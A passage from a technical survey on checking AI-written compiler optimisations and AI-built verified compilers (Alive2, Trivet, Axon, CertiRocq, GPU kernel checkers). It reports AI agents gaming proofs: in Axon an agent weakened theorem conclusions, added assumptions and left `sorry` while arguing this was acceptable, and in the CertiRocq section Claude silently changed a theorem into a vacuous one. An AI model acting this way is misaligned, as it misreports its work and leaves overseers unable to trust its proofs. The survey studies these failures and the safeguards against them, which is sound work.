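```

When y = 0, the source returns 0, but the target has already divided by zero. An x86 processor would stop at the division, but a 64-bit ARM processor would continue, so tests on an ARM machine would pass. The rewrite is still wrong, because a later optimisation may infer from the division that y is never zero.

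If the function instead shifted x by y places and returned 0 for any y of 32 or more, the same move would be correct. An oversized shift only produces poison, and `select` ignores poison in the value it does not choose. LLVM defines oversized shifts this way because x86 and ARM processors give different results for them but don't stop the program. This definition lets the compiler compute a shift early.

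### How Alive2 looks for counterexamples

Alive2 turns these rules into formulas for an SMT solver. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, represent each register by two expressions, its value and a flag for whether it is poison. Each function also has a flag for immediate undefined behaviour. For the two rewrites above, the flags are:

| Rewrite | Flag | In the source | In the target |
|---|---|---|---|
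| Adding `nsw` | result is poison | false | x = 127 |
| Moving the division | immediate undefined behaviour | false | y = 0 |

Alive2 uses the solver to check whether the target's flag can be true when the source's flag is false. Here it can in both cases, and the solver returns the input that makes this happen. If the flags pass, Alive2 checks whether the returned values can differ where the source's value is well defined, and then whether the two versions can leave memory in states that break refinement. If none of these violations is possible, the rewrite is correct within the limits of the check.

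The method finds subtle bugs in human-written compiler code. Lopes and colleagues ran LLVM's test suite through Alive2 and found 121 refinement violations, 15 of them due to Alive2 or to tests designed to fail under an outside tool. They reported 47 compiler bugs. The tests seldom failed in ordinary use because they compare the optimiser's output with expected text, which can itself be wrong.

Real applications are harder. When Lopes and colleagues compiled the database SQLite, optimisation passes changed about 12,200 functions, counting a function again each time a pass or batch of passes changed it. With one minute for each solver call, Alive2 reached these results:

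| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Proved correct within the bound | 2,314 |
| Proved wrong | 38 |
| Ran out of time | 2,102 |
| Ran out of memory | 100 |
| Used an unsupported feature | 7,543 |

Developers have improved Alive2 since 2021, but a longer time limit alone would have helped little. Raising it from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5% across five applications.

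Multiplication and division are especially difficult. A solver usually translates arithmetic on w-bit numbers into a circuit of individual bits, which obscures its algebraic structure. For example, for unsigned whole numbers, (x / y) · y ≤ x follows directly from the definition of division that rounds down. Yet Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* that Alive2 failed to prove it for 32-bit numbers in two hours.

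Alive2 also needs a specific bit width for every number. A proof for 32 bits doesn't cover 64 bits, and a rule with two independent widths requires a separate proof for each combination.

### What a bounded check misses

Loops are a more serious gap when the code comes from an untrusted source. Alive2 copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times and leaves out every run that would need more iterations. Suppose the source erases a secret key of n bytes, and a model's rewrite stops early:

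```c
for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++) key[i] = 0;              // source
for (unsigned i = 0; i < n && i < 100; i++) key[i] = 0;   // target
```

With a bound of 32, the two loops agree on every run that Alive2 checks, so it reports the rewrite as correct. But when n = 200, the rewrite leaves half the key in memory. Alive2 would also accept a rewrite that began writing outside the array at the 101st iteration.

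Alive2 is therefore not sound for loops that can exceed the bound. Lopes and colleagues chose this deliberately because they wanted a tool that LLVM developers would use, and developers ignore tools that raise false alarms. When they tried Alive2 on 36 randomly chosen bug reports, it found 29 of the bugs. One of the missed bugs needed about 65,000 loop iterations to appear, and one involved an infinite loop. The other five depended on a function call changing a local variable through a pointer, which Alive2 did not allow for. A model that keeps rewriting code until it passes the check is more likely than a human developer to produce a bug that Alive2 misses in these ways.

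The bound can be raised, but the number of completed proofs falls as more of them run out of time. A cheaper remedy is a guard. Ye and colleagues describe it for rewrites that are correct only on inputs with some property P:

h(x) = g(x) if P(x) holds, and f(x) otherwise

where f is the original and g the rewrite. If g agrees with f whenever P holds, then h agrees with f everywhere. For the loop above, P could be n ≤ 32, which keeps both loops within the bound that Alive2 has checked. Longer keys would go to the original code. The program pays for one comparison, and the bounded proof now covers every run.

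Anyone who relies on these checks also has to trust the checking tool. Alive2 had about 23,000 lines of C++ in 2021. It relies on LLVM's parser and on the solver Z3, in which Alive2's developers found six bugs that could produce a wrong answer.

### Trivet: a model writes the proof

Proofs in a proof assistant can cover all widths and any number of iterations, but until recently people had to write them. Liao and colleagues use a language model instead. Their system, Trivet, takes two LLVM functions and searches at the same time for a proof of refinement and for a counterexample. The Lean kernel checks the result of either search.

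Ordinary code, without a model, first writes the theorem and a scaffold for its proof. It looks for operations that can cause undefined behaviour, of which Trivet recognises nine kinds, and splits the proof into cases accordingly. If the source triggers immediate undefined behaviour in a case, the target may do anything, so the scaffold closes that case by itself. It also closes the cases where the source returns poison, once it is clear that the target does not trigger immediate undefined behaviour. In the remaining cases, where the source is well defined, the scaffold leaves holes for the model to fill, one for a proof that both functions return the same value and others for proofs that the target avoids each kind of undefined behaviour it could cause.

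One of the examples contains a loop. The source divides n by a, and then counts how often it can subtract b from the result:

```
x = n / a;  q = 0
while x >= b:  x = x - b;  q = q + 1
return q
```

The target returns n / (a · b) directly. All numbers are unsigned 64-bit integers, division rounds down, and a · b neither overflows nor equals zero. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the source program's loop starts at x = 33 and subtracts 4 eight times, and the target also returns 8, because 100 / 12 rounds down to 8.

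The model has to find a loop invariant, and here it proposed

q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a · b)⌋

together with the conditions on a and b. The left side adds the subtractions already made to those still to come. At the start it is 0 + 8, after one round it is 1 + 7, and at the end it is 8 + 0. The model then proved that the invariant holds at the start, that each round preserves it, and that it gives the right answer when the loop ends. It also proved that the target's multiplication cannot overflow and that its division is never by zero. The proof covers any number of iterations.

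A model under pressure to finish a proof might cheat, so Trivet accepts one only if it meets four conditions:

1. The Lean kernel accepts the completed proof.
2. The proof does not contain `sorry` or `admit`, which tell Lean to treat an unproved statement as proved.
3. It uses only Lean's standard axioms. Otherwise the model could add the desired theorem as an axiom.
4. The two functions and the theorem are unchanged. Otherwise the model could prove something easier.

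For a counterexample, the model supplies only numbers, and fixed code turns them into a proof. One faulty rule was meant to work for any two bit widths where the second is larger. The model suggested widths of 2 and 3 bits and an input of 1. With these values, the source returns 0, while the target shifts a 2-bit number by two places and returns poison. Lean confirms this by calculation.

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet with GPT-5.5 on 148 transformations derived from LLVM's public repository, half of them correct and half wrong. Each had a limit of two hours, and a search for a counterexample could make at most five attempts. Trivet proved all 74 correct ones and refuted 73 of the others. For comparison, the same model also had to write complete proofs without the scaffold:

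| Task | Cases | Alive2 | Model without scaffold | Trivet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove, no loop, fixed width | 30 | 20 | 23 | 30 |
| Prove, no loop, any width | 30 | cannot express | 24 | 30 |
| Refute, no loop, fixed width | 30 | 29 | 24 | 30 |
| Refute, no loop, any width | 30 | cannot express | 25 | 30 |
| Prove, with a loop | 14 | not compared | 12 | 14 |
| Refute, with a loop | 14 | not compared | 13 | 13 |

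The unresolved case replaces a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x · n. The arithmetic is right, but if x is poison and n is 0, the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. The model did not produce this input in five attempts.

Liao and colleagues chose half of the fixed-width cases without loops because they were too hard for Alive2 to solve within its usual ten-second limit, which makes the comparison with Alive2 look more lopsided than it is. On the 15 easier correct cases, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet typically took about eight minutes. On the 15 harder ones, Alive2 proved 5 within two hours, while Trivet proved all of them in 21 minutes or less. It makes sense to try Alive2 first and call the model only when Alive2 cannot finish a proof.

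Among loop-free proofs that both versions completed, the scaffold also cut the average cost from $13.23 to $1.47 and the average time from 51 minutes to 12. Even so, checking SQLite's 12,200 changed functions at $1.47 each would cost about $18,000. Trivet is therefore better suited to checking a rule once, before it goes into a compiler, than to checking every function in every build. Its proofs for arbitrary widths help because one proof covers every use of the rule.

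Trivet supports only integer instructions and not reads or writes of memory, which leaves a large gap in checking memory safety. It could check the calculation of an array index but not the store that uses it. Loops in the source program must also have a simple shape, and the target program must not contain any loops.

### Replacing whole algorithms

Ye and colleagues go further and let a coding agent change the algorithm. The agent receives a function f written in Lean, both a programming language and a proof assistant, and must supply a faster function f′ with a proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every x. One function finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list by trying every combination, which takes exponential time. The agent replaced it with a version that stores intermediate results and runs more than 4,000 times as fast. Agents found faster versions, with proofs, for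 156 of 189 small functions.

The gains were smaller in whole applications. Ye and colleagues had agents translate 17 programs from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, then optimise them. Of 51 usage scenarios, 47 became faster, and the average speedup across all 51 was 12%. The proofs compare one Lean program with another. They don't cover the initial translation into Lean, which is the riskiest one and which only testing checks.

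### A model that delays computations

Singh, Feng and Saha (2026), in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, put Alive2 in a loop with a model that performs an optimisation called lazification. Consider this call:

```c
int choose(int use, int v) { return use ? v : 0; }
...
r = choose(flag, expensive(x));
```

C computes `expensive(x)` before calling `choose`, even if `flag` is 0 and `choose` ignores the result. A lazified program instead passes a thunk, which holds the instructions for computing the value, and `choose` runs it only if necessary. This saves time when the program rarely needs the value, but only adds overhead when the program usually needs it.

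An existing tool, Wyvern, makes this choice with hand-written rules. Singh and colleagues trained a version of Code Llama on what Wyvern did to 2,307 functions from eight C projects, including SQLite. Wyvern had lazified 615 of the functions. They then tested the model on the LLVM test suite. Alive2 checked each rewrite, and the model received the error reports.

The model did worse than the rules it had learned from. Its programs ran at least as fast as Wyvern's on 9.8% of benchmarks. On about 76%, it lazified fewer functions and its programs ran slower. The average running time was nearly twice Wyvern's, though the programs were 9.5% smaller. Code Llama is old, and a current model might choose better. Nineteen programs failed their first check, 17 of them only because the model had written invalid IR. All 19 passed after two to nine rounds of correction.

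Singh and colleagues also report that they observed no semantic violations. This is almost guaranteed by the system's design, because it discards whatever Alive2 rejects and keeps only rewrites in which Alive2 found no violation. The claim can only be as strong as Alive2's verdicts. If a function has no loops and uses only features that Alive2 models exactly, acceptance means the rewrite is correct on every input. For a function with loops, acceptance covers only runs within Alive2's bound on loop iterations. They do not report the bound or the number of checks that ended without a verdict.

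They report an average of 2.46 milliseconds per check, which is surprisingly fast. If one check in a thousand had hit a one-minute limit, those checks would have added 60 milliseconds to the average. Perhaps the functions were very simple or the limit was very short.

It is also unclear how Alive2 could confirm lazification. The change affects two functions together, because the caller now passes a thunk and the called function has to expect one. According to its documentation, Alive2 does not support transformations across functions and may report false counterexamples for them. None of this shows that an accepted rewrite was wrong. But only rewrites proved outright can safely run without a guard, so a study of this kind should report separately how many rewrites the checker proved outright, how many it proved only up to a bound, and how many it could not decide.

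### Random search for cryptographic code

*CryptOpt* (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) avoids these problems by working on a narrower kind of program. It generates assembly code for the arithmetic inside cryptography, such as multiplying two numbers of about 255 bits modulo a large prime. Programmers have long written such routines by hand because C compilers do not produce fast enough code.

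The search makes a small random change to the assembly program, such as reordering instructions or replacing one, and times both versions on the actual processor. It keeps the faster version and repeats. A checker then compares the assembly with the source. It executes both symbolically, so that each output becomes a formula in the inputs, and simplifies the formulas until they match. The checker has a machine-checked soundness proof in Rocq, so the final theorem depends on little more than the source program and the semantics of x86 assembly.

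This arithmetic has no loops or branches, so the checker needs no bound. It needs only the algebraic rules that such code uses. On recent Intel processors, the results were the fastest known implementations of arithmetic for Curve25519, which secures many web connections, and for the curve that Bitcoin uses. As with any verified validator, a language model could replace the random search without a new proof.

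### Vectorised loops

Processors have vector instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once. To use them, a compiler has to regroup the work of a loop, and this is easy to get wrong. Alive2 found a bug of this kind in LLVM. The source added four 8-bit numbers in order, with the `nsw` flag on every addition:

((a + b) + c) + d

The vectorised version computed a + c and b + d together, then added the two sums. If a = 100, b = −100, c = 100 and d = −100, the source produces intermediate sums of 0 and 100 and returns 0. The vectorised version computes 100 + 100 = 200, which is too large for a signed 8-bit number, so the result is poison. LLVM's developers fixed this by dropping the flags. The sums then wrap round to −56 and 56, which add to 0.

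*LLM-Vectorizer* (2024) describes a system in which a language model rewrites C loops with vector instructions. *AutoVecCoder* (2026) credits the system with speedups of up to 9.4 times. Checksum testing showed that 24 of the rewrites were wrong, while Alive2 refuted 61. Alive2 often ran out of time, and it settled 31 more cases only after the formulas were simplified. Ye and colleagues report that Alive2 accepts only 38.2% of the system's test programs.

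Bounded checking is poorly suited to vectorised loops. If one iteration of the target does the work of 32 in the source, the checker must unroll the source at least 64 times to cover two iterations of the target. A later system, VecTrans, has the model rewrite the loop into a form that the compiler's own vectoriser can handle. It also checks the rewrites with Alive2, but the vectoriser runs afterwards, so its output needs a separate check.

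### GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a program that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). AI companies have a strong incentive to let models write these programs, because even small speedups save a lot of money. Tests are a weak safeguard. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found that 39.5% of the kernels one optimisation system accepted were incorrect.

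In *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) built what they call the first equivalence checker for ML GPU kernels and applied it to kernels optimised by people, models and compilers. *ProofWright* (2025) used language models to write annotations for a verification tool. It established memory safety and the absence of data races for 74% of the model-written kernels in one set of tasks. A data race occurs when one thread writes to a location while another reads or writes it, so that the result depends on timing. *ProofWright* established equivalence only for some simple kernels.

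The newest system, LARK (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), compares a kernel with a short reference program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A kernel usually works in phases, separated by barriers at which threads wait for each other. LARK first proves that, within each phase, no thread writes to a location that another uses. The order of the threads then makes no difference, so the rest of the proof, which agents write in Lean, can treat them as running one after another.

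The model GLM 5.3 completed proofs for 10 of 12 kernels, each for a different basic task. Claude Opus 5.5 completed proofs for all five kernels in a harder set. LARK also rejected all 42 kernels in which the researchers had planted a mistake, such as a missing barrier. Of ten kernels from widely used software, nine passed. LARK rejected the tenth because of a real data race, which was harmless because the program discarded the value. Most of these proofs are for slightly altered kernels, for instance with a 64-bit index changed to a 32-bit one.

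LARK does not guarantee memory safety. Its GPU model has unlimited memory, so a kernel that writes past the end of its output array only changes an unused location, and the equivalence theorem still holds. On a real GPU, the same write could corrupt other data. The PyTorch program has no addresses, so memory safety needs a separate proof about the kernel, just as return addresses need one in machine code.

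Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, require each kernel to pass both an equivalence check and a safety check. Their system proves equivalence in Lean and uses VerCors to check memory accesses and data races. Claude Opus 5's kernels passed the equivalence check on all 30 tasks and both checks on 22. GPT-5.6 Terra's kernels passed both on 11.

LARK uses exact real numbers, whereas Browne and colleagues use the 32-bit floating-point numbers that the GPU computes with. In that format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore changes nothing, but adding 2 gives 16,777,218. A kernel that adds numbers in a new order can be equivalent under LARK's definition but not under Browne and colleagues' definition. Reordering is a common way to gain speed, so the stricter definition excludes many useful kernels.

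The check's strictness can also be useful. It rejected a kernel by Claude Opus 5 that was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero but left −0.0 unchanged, where the reference returns +0.0. The model found a correct version on a later attempt. However, a small, unverified compiler first turns the parallel kernel into a sequential program, and the Lean equivalence proof covers only that sequential program.

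## Proving the compiler correct when an AI writes it

Translation validation requires a new check for every program, and the checker may run out of time on any of them. A verified compiler needs only one proof, which covers every program the compiler accepts. John McCarthy and James Painter published an early proof of this kind in 1967, for a compiler of arithmetic expressions. Proofs for realistic languages came some forty years later and took experts years to write. In 2026 AI agents began to write both the proofs and the compilers.

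### How one proof covers every program

An early pass in many compilers flattens nested expressions. For example, it turns `x = (a + b) * (a - c)` into three simple instructions that use temporary variables:

```
t1 = a + b
t2 = a - c
x  = t1 * t2
```

To prove this pass correct for all programs, one defines a simulation relation R between states of the source program and states of the target program. Here R(s, t) holds if the two programs are at corresponding points and every source variable has the same value in both. The temporaries may contain anything. The proof then has to establish three facts:

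1. Start: R holds between the two starting states.
2. Step: if R(s, t) holds and s → s′, then the target can go from t, in one or more steps, to some t′ with R(s′, t′).
3. End: if R(s, t) holds and the source has finished in s, then the target has finished in t with the same results.

By induction, the two programs correspond for as long as the source runs. If the source finishes, the target finishes with the same results. The target also runs forever whenever the source does, because it takes at least one step for each source step.

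When a pass deletes instructions, the source program sometimes takes a step while the target takes none, so the proof can't require one or more target steps for every source step. It must then assign a whole number to each source state and show that the number decreases whenever the target takes no step. Because a whole number can't decrease forever, the source can't keep running forever without the target taking a step. Without this condition, the theorem would allow a compiler to replace an endless loop with a program that has stopped.

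These facts show that the target can do whatever the source does. As in CompCert, refinement follows if the target is deterministic. Yallop's *Verified compilation* also lists a stronger guarantee called bisimulation, in which the source S and target C have the same behaviours (S ⇓ B ⇔ C ⇓ B for every behaviour B). This is too strict for the C language, which allows parts of some expressions to be evaluated in more than one order. The compiler picks one order, so the target can lack behaviours that the source allows.

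The step fact splits into one case for each kind of statement in the language. The case for an assignment needs a lemma about expressions. Suppose the temporaries up to tₙ are already in use when the compiler reaches an expression e. After the code for e has run:

- (a) its result is in a known place and equals the value of e in the source;
- (b) the source variables have not changed;
- (c) the temporaries t₁ to tₙ have not changed.

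The proof goes by induction on the size of e. For a product e₁ · e₂, the code for e₁ leaves its value in a temporary, by (a). The code for e₂ runs next and does not overwrite that temporary, by (c), so the multiplication uses the right two numbers. Clause (c) doesn't matter to the compiler's users, but the case for products fails without it. Finding such extra clauses is a large part of the work in a compiler proof.

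Clause (b) fails if a programmer names a variable `t1`, so the compiler has to reject such names or choose different temporaries. Every new kind of statement or expression adds a case to each such proof, and may force changes to the lemmas that all the other cases depend on.

Each pass gets its own relation. If R₁ links the source program to an intermediate program and R₂ links that program to the target, their composition relates a source state s to a target state u when some intermediate state t satisfies R₁(s, t) and R₂(t, u). The proofs for the passes then combine into a theorem about the whole compiler, and the relations do not appear in the final theorem.

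### What it cost people

The two best-known verified compilers written by people are CompCert and CakeML, which compiles a version of the functional language ML. Rinard's *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) reports that the first version of CompCert took about two person-years and 38,000 lines, of which 14% was the compiler, 10% specifications and 76% proofs and their supporting material. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives figures of three person-years and 42,000 lines. CakeML took several developers years of work, judging by the published papers.

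Much of this effort goes into later changes. A new language feature or a faster algorithm can break proofs in many places, and an expert then has to repair them. This is one reason verified compilers have had fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM.

### Axon

Rinard supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which wrote Axon's language definition, compiler, machine model and proofs, all in Lean. Axon has 38,188 lines, almost exactly as many as the first CompCert, but it took 34 days. Of those lines, 30,997 are theorems and their proofs. Rinard did not examine the verified code because Lean's kernel had checked the proofs about it.

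The comparison with CompCert favors Axon because C is a far larger language than Axon's source language, which resembles an early Fortran. Axon's language has 64-bit integers, floating-point numbers and Booleans, one-dimensional arrays of these, `if`, `while` and print commands. It has no user-defined procedures or dynamic memory allocation.

The compiler has these parts:

| Part | Approximate lines | Basis for trusting it |
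|---|---|---|
| Parser for the source text | 650 | none: unverified |
| Semantics of the source language | 200 | people must read it |
| Flattening and code generation | not given separately | proof for all programs |
| Optimisations, including certificate generators | 1,350 | a certificate for each use |
| Certificate checker | 1,000, plus 4,500 of proof | proof for all certificates |
| Model of ARM assembly | 500 | people must read it or test it |
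| Printer for the assembly text | 580 | none: unverified |

The unoptimised path from source to assembly has a simulation proof of the kind described above. The optimisations have no such proof, but each one supplies a certificate. If the checker rejects the certificate, the compiler discards that optimisation and continues with the program as it was.

Three kinds of theorem describe the result. As before, Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler translates S into C.

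- **Characterisation:** if Comp(S) = OK(C), then every run of C halts normally, stops with a division-by-zero error, stops with an out-of-bounds error, or runs forever.
- **Refinement:** if Comp(S) = OK(C) and C can end in one of these four ways, then S can too. If C halts normally, every variable and array declared in S has the same final value in both programs.
- **Totality:** the compiler succeeds on every well-formed S.

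A program is well-formed if its types are correct, it declares no variable twice, it contains no `goto`, and it uses no name reserved for the compiler. Clause (b) required the last condition. These conditions are mild, so the totality theorem is not trivial.

The characterisation theorem also closes the loophole in which a target with no behaviour on paper satisfies refinement trivially.

Division by zero and out-of-bounds access are both controlled stops in Axon's source language, so refinement applies even to programs with these bugs.

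However, the theorems compare only outcomes, not intermediate steps. If the source stops with an out-of-bounds error, a target that writes past the end of the array before stopping with the same error also satisfies them. Axon's code generator tests the index first, so it should not produce such a program, but a safety policy that forbids the write itself requires a separate theorem about the target's stores.

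### What an Axon certificate contains

Suppose an optimisation replaces a variable with its known value:

```
original:             optimised:
1: d = 4              1: d = 4
2: q = n / d          2: q = n / 4
3: a[i] = q           3: a[i] = q
```

The certificate has three main parts. The first consists of invariants about one program at a time, such as "at line 2 of the original, d = 4". The second relates the two programs, for example "at line 3, q has the same value in both". The third lists the path that the original program takes during each step of the optimised one. Here every path is a single step. If an optimisation fuses a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, that instruction corresponds to a path of two steps.

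The checker works through the steps symbolically. At line 2, the optimised program sets q to n / 4 and the original sets it to n / d. Substituting d = 4 makes the two expressions identical, which confirms the claim about line 3. The certificate is in effect a simulation proof for this one pair of programs. The optimisation supplies R, and the checker verifies the steps.

The checker tests 31 conditions in all. Two of them, which *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* sets out, stop an optimisation from introducing a fault:

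- Every division in the optimised program must correspond to a division in the original. Either both divide by the same variable, with the same value in both programs, or the new divisor is a nonzero constant and an invariant proves that the original divisor is nonzero too.
- Every array access must correspond to an access of the same kind, a read or a write, to the same array. The array must have the same size in both programs, and the two indices must have the same value.

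The example passes the division rule because the invariant gives d = 4, and 4 is a nonzero constant. If the program had set d to 0, the rule would reject `n / 0`, even though the original also divides by zero. The rejection would only prevent a pointless optimisation.

The array rule catches a mistake that optimisers can easily make. If a loop reads `a[k]` on every iteration and `k` never changes, an optimiser may move the read in front of the loop to avoid repeating it. But if the loop runs zero times, the original program never reads `a[k]`, and `k` may be out of range. The moved read then has no counterpart in the original, so the checker rejects the certificate.

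Refinement also forbids an optimisation from removing a fault. For example, a compiler can't delete `q = n / d` just because q is never used, since when d is zero the original program stops and the new one continues. The two rules above cover only new faults, but the checker has a soundness proof, so some other condition must exclude this case. It is probably the requirement that the original program can follow the path in the certificate, because it can't get past a division by zero.

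The compiler removes redundant bounds tests later, during code generation. An analysis produces candidate lower and upper limits for integer variables, which can show that an index is always in range. Verified code checks these limits before using them.

### An incorrect optimisation that is still useful

One of Axon's optimisations moves constant assignments out of loops. The first version of this optimisation assumed that a variable assigned a constant anywhere in a loop has that value throughout the loop. This is false if the loop assigns the variable 3 in one place and 5 in another, and the checker rejected the certificate for such a loop. On loops that assign only one value to each variable, the assumption was true and the checker accepted the certificate. A compiler with a verified checker can therefore use an optimisation that is wrong in general, as long as it is right often enough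 to be worth running.

The checker can also be too strict. Its division rule originally placed a condition on the number being divided, which does not affect whether the division faults, so it rejected valid certificates. Random testing with one program generator later led to 13 repairs for rejected certificates. Seven of these changed the checker, and each time the agent had to update the soundness proof. None of the rejections had let wrong code through.

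The proofs for the rest of the compiler exposed a different kind of bug. The code generator produced no instruction for copying a floating-point variable from memory to a register, and the agent had to add the missing case to complete the proof. Another proof relied on the assumption that writing to one register leaves the others unchanged. This was false because Axon had separate names for integer and Boolean registers, and two names could refer to the same physical register. The agent fixed this by adding a test to the certificate checker.

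Ordinary tests found the more obvious bugs sooner. In one of these bugs, the code for computing a remainder overwrote a register before it had finished using the old value, a failure that clause (c) excludes. Rinard used tests because a test run takes seconds, while a proof attempt may take hours before it fails.

### How the agent behaved when proofs were hard

The agent spent nearly all of its working time searching for proofs. New features were usually far ahead of the proofs, and Axon was unverified for most of its 34 days.

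The agent sometimes got stuck trying to prove a theorem that was false, or true but very difficult, when the better solution was to change the compiler. For instance, several properties of intermediate programs became easy to prove once the compiler recorded the type of every temporary. Rinard had to suggest that the agent consider such changes. At other times he asked the agent why it was having trouble, and its explanation gave him an idea for another approach.

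Under pressure, the AI also weakened the conclusion of a theorem, added assumptions, or left part of a proof as `sorry` and argued that this was acceptable. A search for `sorry` finds the incomplete proofs, but weakening a conclusion or adding an assumption produces a complete proof of the wrong theorem, which the kernel accepts.

The defence is to read the statements, which for Axon means the top-level theorems, the 200 lines that define the source language and the 500 that model the processor. That is still far less than 38,188 lines. Rinard only scanned the two definitions and found them broadly plausible, but later tests exposed faults in the processor model. Axon also assumes, without proof, that the processor's floating-point operations match those of the language and that a + b equals b + a in floating-point arithmetic.

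### How fast Axon's code runs

Rinard compared Axon with gfortran, the GNU Fortran compiler, on the Livermore benchmarks, a set of 24 small numerical programs. Axon's optimisations made its code more than five times as fast on average, so the certificates still allow useful optimisation. Axon's optimised code was faster than gfortran's unoptimised code on 21 of the 24 programs, but took 2.18 times as long on average as gfortran's code at optimisation level 2.

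Part of the gap comes from safety checks on array indices, which Axon performs and the Fortran programs do not. Weaker register allocation and a lack of vector instructions account for much of the rest. On one program, which searches for the smallest element, Axon was five times as fast as gfortran, apparently because gfortran used an instruction that makes each step wait for the previous one.

Compilation is slow. The largest program took 103 seconds to compile with Axon's optimisations and 0.14 seconds with gfortran's. For simple optimisations, checking certificates took about 90% or more of the optimisation time. For register allocation, the most complex optimisation, checking took less than 2%.

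### Should an optimisation have a proof or a certificate?

Both methods give the same guarantee for the output code, so the choice between them depends on effort and speed. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard (2026) had Claude Code build the same three optimisations both ways: removing code that can never run, removing assignments whose values are never read, and replacing variables with known constants.

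| Optimisation | Agent time with certificates | Agent time with a full proof | Ratio | Lines of proof added for the full proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable code | 18 min | 5 h 58 min | 19.9 | 4,348 |
| Unreachable code and dead assignments | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 11 min | 7.6 | 8,158 |
| Constants | 1 h 10 min | 9 h 40 min | 8.3 | 6,131 |

The optimisations with certificates needed no proofs of their own, but some needed a more capable checker, and each change to the checker meant updating its proof. Counting that work lowers the ratios to between 3.5 and 4.3. These figures still exclude the work that went into the original checker, which already existed. A project that needs only one simple optimisation might do better to prove it correct directly.

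The proofs also affected the code, because the agent kept narrowing the task to make them easier. It first replaced unreachable instructions with `halt` instead of removing them, and its first dead-assignment pass handled only three of nine kinds of assignment. It also preferred slow algorithms with simple proofs, such as going through the entire program again after every change. Rinard had it undo most of these choices, which meant changing the proofs each time.

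On the largest benchmark, the proved version of the constants optimisation took 4.1 seconds. The version with certificates took 0.43 seconds, almost all of it spent on checking. On small programs the proved version was often faster, because it had nothing to check.

Rinard suggests using certificates while an optimisation is still changing and proving it once it has settled. For an AI-driven compiler, the basic translation is the best candidate for a full proof because it changes rarely, its cases are mostly routine, and totality depends on it as the fallback. Optimisations that an agent revises every week are better suited to a checker. During Axon's development, the agent suggested a new rule for choosing which variables to keep in registers. The rule made some programs up to 1.85 times as fast, took a few minutes to implement, and required no changes to any proof.

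These results cover three simple optimisations, one model and one supervisor. Rinard expects a larger gap for harder optimisations such as register allocation. Better models will shorten the proof times, but a certificate will probably still take less work for code that keeps changing, because the agent doesn't have to prove anything about the algorithm.

### Adapting a human proof

The agent's task is easier when someone has already proved something similar. CertiRocq is a verified compiler for the programming language inside the proof assistant Rocq. One of its passes names every intermediate result, much as flattening does. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou describes how Claude Code wrote the correctness proof for this pass in about four days, with no human-written proof code. She had earlier attempted the proof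 by hand and put it aside.

Paraskevopoulou's template was the proof for a related pass, which had taken experts several months. The new proof is over 40% longer, at about 7,800 lines against 5,300 when she first counted, or 6,000 against 4,200 in the published version. The template made a large difference. Claude had first tried to finish an abandoned partial proof of about 1,200 lines, but ended up repeating itself without making progress. It succeeded after Paraskevopoulou told it to start again and follow the template's structure. She then chose which case to work on next and explained the reasoning in plain English where Claude got stuck. Claude worked alone for many hours at a time.

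Claude also changed a theorem without telling her. The older proof showed that programs that never finish still never finish after compilation. It gave each program a supply of fuel, which the program uses up as it runs. If the source runs out on every finite supply, and the target always needs at least as much fuel as the source, then the target never finishes either. But this pass can make programs shorter, so the target sometimes needs less. For example, applying one variable to another uses three units in the source and two in the target.

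CakeML's developers solve this problem by inserting instructions that do nothing except use fuel. Claude instead removed the lower limit from the statement and supplied a value of zero. Every program runs out of fuel when it starts with none, so the new statement was true but useless. The change was discovered only because the top-level theorem, which needed the original statement, could not be proved. The first finished proof therefore covered only programs that terminate. By April, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, AI models had extended it to programs that never terminate and to a richer source language, though "not without frustration".

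### Basis's attempt at JavaScript

Basis, an AI research organisation, attempted a much more ambitious project, using agents to try to build a verified compiler from JavaScript to WebAssembly. The agents produced 93,516 lines, more than twice as many as Axon has, but did not finish. The proofs had 14 gaps and relied on 17 axioms, and some simulation relations made the theorems about them vacuous.

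A vacuous relation is easy to write by accident. Suppose R(s, t) is false whenever the source is about to call a function. The case for function calls begins "if R(s, t) holds", so it is true whatever the compiler does, and the proof assistant accepts it at once.

A complete proof would expose a faulty definition of R. R has to hold at the start and after every step, so a relation that excludes function calls fails at the step that leads to one. A relation that is too loose fails at the end, because it doesn't imply that the results are the same. Nobody therefore has to trust the relation in a finished compiler proof. But if the step that would fail is one of the gaps, or an axiom asserts it, the faulty definition goes undetected. Any of the fourteen gaps in the 93,516 lines could hide a mistake that invalidates thousands of lines around it, so the small number of gaps doesn't show that the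 project is nearly done.

*VerifiedJS Agent Dashboard*, which appears to be a status page from an early stage of the same experiment, lists simple arithmetic programs that compiled and ran. Programs with function calls also compiled, but the WebAssembly engine rejected them because they called helper functions that did not exist. When agents got stuck on a proof goal, they recorded it in a shared file, which every agent had to read before starting a proof.

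### Later compilers by AI agents

*Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, March 2026) presents Radix, a small language that ten AI agents built in a weekend, with none of the code written by de Moura. It has 52 theorems with complete proofs and five verified optimisations in about 7,400 lines. Radix runs programs in an interpreter and produces no machine code, so verifying it does not require a model of a processor.

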